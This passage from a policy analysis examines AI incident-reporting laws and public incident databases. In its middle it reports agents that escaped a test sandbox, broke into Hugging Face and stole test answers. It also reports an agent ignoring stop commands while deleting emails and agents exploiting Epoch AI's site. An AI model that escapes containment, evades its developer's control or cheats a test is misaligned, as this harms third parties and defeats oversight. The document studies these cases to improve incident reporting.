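2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

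A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

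These definitions leave some large gaps. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. A health department, by comparison, would want to hear about stolen anthrax even if nobody had died.

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, allow 72 hours. Illinois's requirements to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

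Illinois requires only a brief report. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and may amend the report later. This largely addresses Wiley's complaint about long questionnaires, but it leaves out most of the detail an investigator would want. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report but do not face these fines.

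Like disease reports, these reports are confidential. Illinois exempts them from its freedom-of-information law, and California exempts them from its Public Records Act. The public will get periodic summaries instead. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and Illinois's is due two years later.

Illinois has something like Geer's voluntary tier. It encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, and the public may submit reports too. But whether reporting is compulsory or voluntary depends on the size of the model, and the Act has no provision specifically encouraging developers to report near misses involving their largest models.

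The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had this duty since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026. A separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, was also due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028. The Act's threshold for reporting is much lower than 50 deaths, but an incident must still involve harm to qualify.

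### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own internal testing. It had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. For the test it had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents built on the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

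Arnold and Llerena ask whether the state laws required OpenAI to report the breach. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or mass damage, and the breach caused none of these. Arnold and Llerena therefore examine each element of the fourth kind.

They think the models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. On another reading, the models simply used every available means to complete the task. In its public account, OpenAI did not say whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. A legal test of deception is also difficult to apply if it depends on what an AI agent intended.

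The law also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The breach happened during an evaluation meant to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so they think the breach arguably falls outside this exclusion.

They have the most trouble with the requirement that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Financial harm was limited and nobody was injured, so the breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It did reveal dangerous capabilities, but so do most improvements in AI models.

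OpenAI's critics have a better argument here than Arnold and Llerena allow. The statutory list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of a developer's control. The breach looks like an example of each, but it was not catastrophic in scale. A lawyer would have to argue that models which did this to Hugging Face could foreseeably do something similar to a hospital network, for example, and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the incident didn't demonstrate that.

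The developer has to report only if all three elements are met, so moderate doubt about each one creates serious doubt about whether a report is required. If a lawyer gives each element a 60% chance of being met, and the three are independent, the chance that the developer has to report is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

In July 2026 the question was mostly about California's law, since the other two laws had not yet taken effect. A report required by that law might have added little to the summary OpenAI published voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still wanted to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. They want regulators to have the power to specify what reports must contain and to investigate serious cases.

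Their broader criticism is that these laws require a report only once certain facts are established, even though establishing them can take the very investigation that the report would start. A developer may need weeks to determine whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident points to greater danger, and until then it can reasonably say that it has nothing to report. A threshold of proven harm also captures incidents the government will already know about, such as one that has killed 50 people. The government could learn most from surprising events that did little damage, but these fall below the threshold.

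Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but "unexpected" is at least as vague as CIRCIA's "substantial", and companies would again complain of over-reporting. Arnold and Llerena accept a wide category because only the most serious events would need an urgent or detailed report, and developers could include many of the others in periodic summaries.

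Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. As introduced, it would require a report within 72 hours of unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model against its developer, or loss of control, whether or not anyone was harmed. This is much closer to how disease law works. The bill would also override the three state laws' rules on incident reporting. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as a loss of control, though Arnold and Llerena warn that this term, too, is hard to define. They would require a report for any loss of control, but also for some other incidents.

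### Compulsory reports, voluntary reports or both

Geer proposed voluntary reporting for events below the threshold, and some proposals for AI have the same two tiers. The hybrid framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University combines mandatory reports of serious AI incidents with voluntary reports of others. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim consider a similar combination in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws precedents from nine case studies in safety-critical industries. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, has proposed a hub where all reporting would be voluntary. The similarities to Geer's design are weak evidence of his influence, because he and Danzig took the voluntary tier from aviation and others could easily have done the same.

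The evidence from other fields favours two tiers over a purely voluntary hub. Voluntary reporting works for ASIAS, which rewards and protects the airlines that take part. Victims of serious cyberattacks have less to gain and more to fear from reporting, and four out of five of Hive's victims did not go to the police. Arnold and Llerena also observe that a voluntary system exposes companies that co-operate to more criticism than those that do not. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI volunteered a summary and drew intense public scrutiny, which a developer that kept quiet would have avoided.

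The voluntary tier may also work less well for AI than for aviation. An airline in ASIAS can stay anonymous among almost 50. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so knowledgeable readers of an anonymous report about a strange event at one of them would have very few companies to guess from. Removing the company's name would not be enough to keep the report confidential, so access to it would have to be restricted.

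## What AI incident databases can measure

The reports that the American state laws require are confidential, so outsiders who want to know how often AI systems do harm mostly rely on AI incident databases. These are public collections of incidents that usually come from press reports and volunteers. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and some definitions also include near misses.

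### Two collections of news stories

The AI Incident Database (AIID), founded by Sean McGregor, accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms from anyone, and human editors decide whether each report describes a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors had read a news article and passed it on. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had reached 1828.

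The number of incidents recorded depends heavily on where people look for them. Between May and July 2026 the editors added 148 incidents, including a large group from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that faked election videos had prompted a search back through Kosovo's local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger and mostly automatic collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. In early December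 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from the 14,530 Mengesha and colleagues found earlier that year.

Many of these entries are not events in the ordinary sense. On 2 December, for example, the hazards included Elon Musk's warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit reported a month after an injury may become a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, 77 of the monitor's entries for 2025 matched. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

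Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged them with the AIID and a third database. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

### Why a count rises

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

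In a hypothetical example, a chatbot holds 10 million conversations in a year, one in 100,000 causes harm, and one harm in ten reaches the database. That makes 100 harms and 10 recorded incidents. If the database records 20 incidents the next year, each conversation may have become twice as likely to cause harm. The count would also double, with the chatbot no less safe, if people used it twice as much or if greater interest from journalists doubled the share of harms recorded.

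The share of harms recorded also varies with the kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. A fatal robotaxi crash is likely to pass every filter, but harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't. Health departments lose cases of shigellosis at similar stages, and epidemiologists have estimated the losses at each one, but nobody has done so for AI incidents generally.

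The OECD partly corrects for growing press interest by comparing incidents with other AI news. According to its monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage. But incidents' share of AI news can fall because journalists are writing more about AI companies' profits, so it is a poor measure of safety.

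### Self-driving cars in California

For self-driving cars, press-based counts can be checked against better data. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and total miles driven each year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID. The paper, which McGregor co-authored, draws openly on disease surveillance but does not cite Geer.

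Abraham and colleagues compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AIID, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, with California's collision reports from January 2019 onward. The AIID never had more than four such incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a single month.

The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Variation in one series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Late press coverage does not explain the mismatch, since allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

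Abraham and colleagues then applied one set of rules to both series, labelling each month with a phase of risk such as "rapid expansion". The AIID's labels matched those of the other series in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and here it is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. These percentages may be unreliable, because the paper counts 85 months in a period whose dates span 74.

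The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose slightly over the following six months because of press attention. Anyone relying on the press record could have concluded that the suspension had failed.

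Some of the disagreement, however, comes from the databases counting different things. The AIID's self-driving incidents include directions that the navigation app Waze gave drivers during a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Neither is a collision that a testing company would report to California. The AIID also had no incidents in more than half the months. Those months received a label that no month in the state's series received, so the two series could not match in those months.

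Abraham and colleagues used the mileage reports to estimate the number of incidents per million miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, this rate appeared to fall while the AIID's monthly incident count stayed roughly flat. But the fall was not statistically significant. If the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The incidents and miles are also poorly matched, because the mileage covers only California while the incidents include some from elsewhere.

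Compulsory national crash reports give a clearer result. Mengesha and colleagues used federal records of 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that self-driving cars travelled 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork, because it depends on whether Waymo, the largest operator, drove 49% or 68% of all self-driving miles. Using these shares gives a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

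This is good evidence that compulsory reports can reveal changes that press coverage misses, but much weaker evidence that a reporting law would work as well for other kinds of AI. Self-driving cars are a single technology with few operators, all of whom need permits, and their collisions are fairly obvious. California also requires operators to report both collisions and miles driven. Geer proposed requiring only failure reports, which would have provided the collisions but not the rate per mile.

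### Six phases and an expert panel

Governments had to act during the COVID-19 pandemic even though their case counts were poor, so they often worked with broad phases such as "acceleration" and "decline". Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one.
2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
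3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated.** Incidents are growing faster than use of the technology.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated.** The rate is high and steady, and countermeasures have made little difference.
5. **Endemic and mitigated.** Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects.
6. **Rare and mitigated.** Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls are working.

The phase is meant to guide the response. A regulator might only monitor incidents during the first two phases and require audits or reports during the third and fourth. An incident type can move back to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

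Abraham and colleagues propose that experts choose the phase, because their statistical methods could not recover the pattern in California's collision records from AIID data alone. An expert knows things that a monthly count leaves out, such as which companies have started operating and which cars still had a human supervisor. As a demonstration, they excluded the Tesla incidents, because those cars had a human supervisor, and read the remaining reports. They identified three events: Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, a Cruise crash in 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and the 2023 accident that led to Cruise's withdrawal. Two of these events matched important changes in the state's collision record.

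The demonstration did not test an expert panel, since no panel met and Abraham and colleagues already had the state's data, which they used in the same paper. They also assumed that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, and therefore that incidents should follow miles driven. But a panel would need to decide whether each mile had become safer. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A proper test would give independent experts only the press record and compare their conclusions with the state's data.

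### Deepfakes

Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of people's faces or voices, are a harder case because nobody counts how many are made. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for exposure, they used "stars", the bookmarks users give projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halving the weight of old stars every two years, and also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake".

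The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, whereas the raw count surged only in 2023. The finding held under different statistical settings, but that doesn't show that stars measure use well, since one person may star a program and never open it while another makes thousands of fakes with it. From February to September 2025 the AIID averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period Abraham and colleagues identified, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had also grown. They leave open whether the danger itself had subsided.

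The choice of phase is just as uncertain. Deepfakes since March 2022 are "endemic and mitigated" under the six-phase rules but "endemic and unmitigated" under a simplified three-phase set. Abraham and colleagues prefer the second label because no outside intervention has been shown to produce a lasting reduction in risk. They do report a significant fall after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but the AIID was then adding about one deepfake incident every three months, so a few news stories could have determined the result.

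Mengesha and colleagues, whose paper shares three co-authors with the deepfake study, judged deepfake scams unclassifiable, along with AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial companies. Attackers do not disclose their tools, and failed attacks go unreported. Geer's "sentient opponents" are a problem for these counts too.

Such labels can spread quickly. In February 2026, Atherton published an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

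Even a correct diagnosis might not help much, because no operator can shut down deepfake software. Users have copied the programs thousands of times, and nobody can recall them. By contrast, Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. However good the reports on deepfakes were, the CDC's third capability, a team able to take charge, would be largely missing. Such a team could still approach the platforms that spread the fakes, where Abraham and colleagues think intervention is most likely to work.

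### Chatbots and AI agents

Mengesha and colleagues offer something close to a case definition for chatbots. Their template is to count the harmful events that occur in a given period among a given group exposed to a given risk. In their main example, the exposure is a conversation in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Such a conversation counts as a case if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

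They estimated both quantities from figures that OpenAI had published, combined with data on the number of people using chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

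By these estimates, the number of harmful chatbot responses per conversation fell, but the total number grew. The AIID entries alone would suggest a sixfold increase in harm.

The improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from its figures that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The 33% is an average of these, weighted by use. OpenAI had tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones could differ. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the percentages to other companies' chatbots, although Google, for one, had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

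There are no comparable published figures for AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on other computer systems. The AIID includes one incident in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop, and another in which agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during a safety test. One possible case definition covering both is "an agent takes, or tries to take, an action that the affected person or organisation has not authorised".

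The denominator could be tasks, hours of operation or individual actions, and the choice can determine whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks in January, taking 10 actions per task, and 50 of the actions are unauthorised. In June they complete a million longer tasks, taking 40 actions per task, and 100 of the actions are unauthorised. The rate per million tasks has doubled from 50 to 100, while the rate per million actions has halved from 5 to 2.5. A customer deciding whether to hand over a task needs the rate per task, and an engineer checking whether the agents have become more reliable at each step needs the rate per action.

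The companies that build and use AI systems hold most of the necessary data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive incident data on their own systems, while public databases contain only published or volunteered information. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends obtaining audit data from organisations that deploy AI, including logs of failures caught before they took effect. These logs would give researchers near misses and the denominators for failure rates.

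Companies seldom volunteer such information in their public filings. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the SEC and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them in those filings. The Illinois law would not provide this information either, because the brief incident report it requires need not include how much people used the model. California's mileage rule is a precedent for requiring companies to report usage separately. An AI developer could report its monthly totals of conversations and agent actions without revealing what any user typed.
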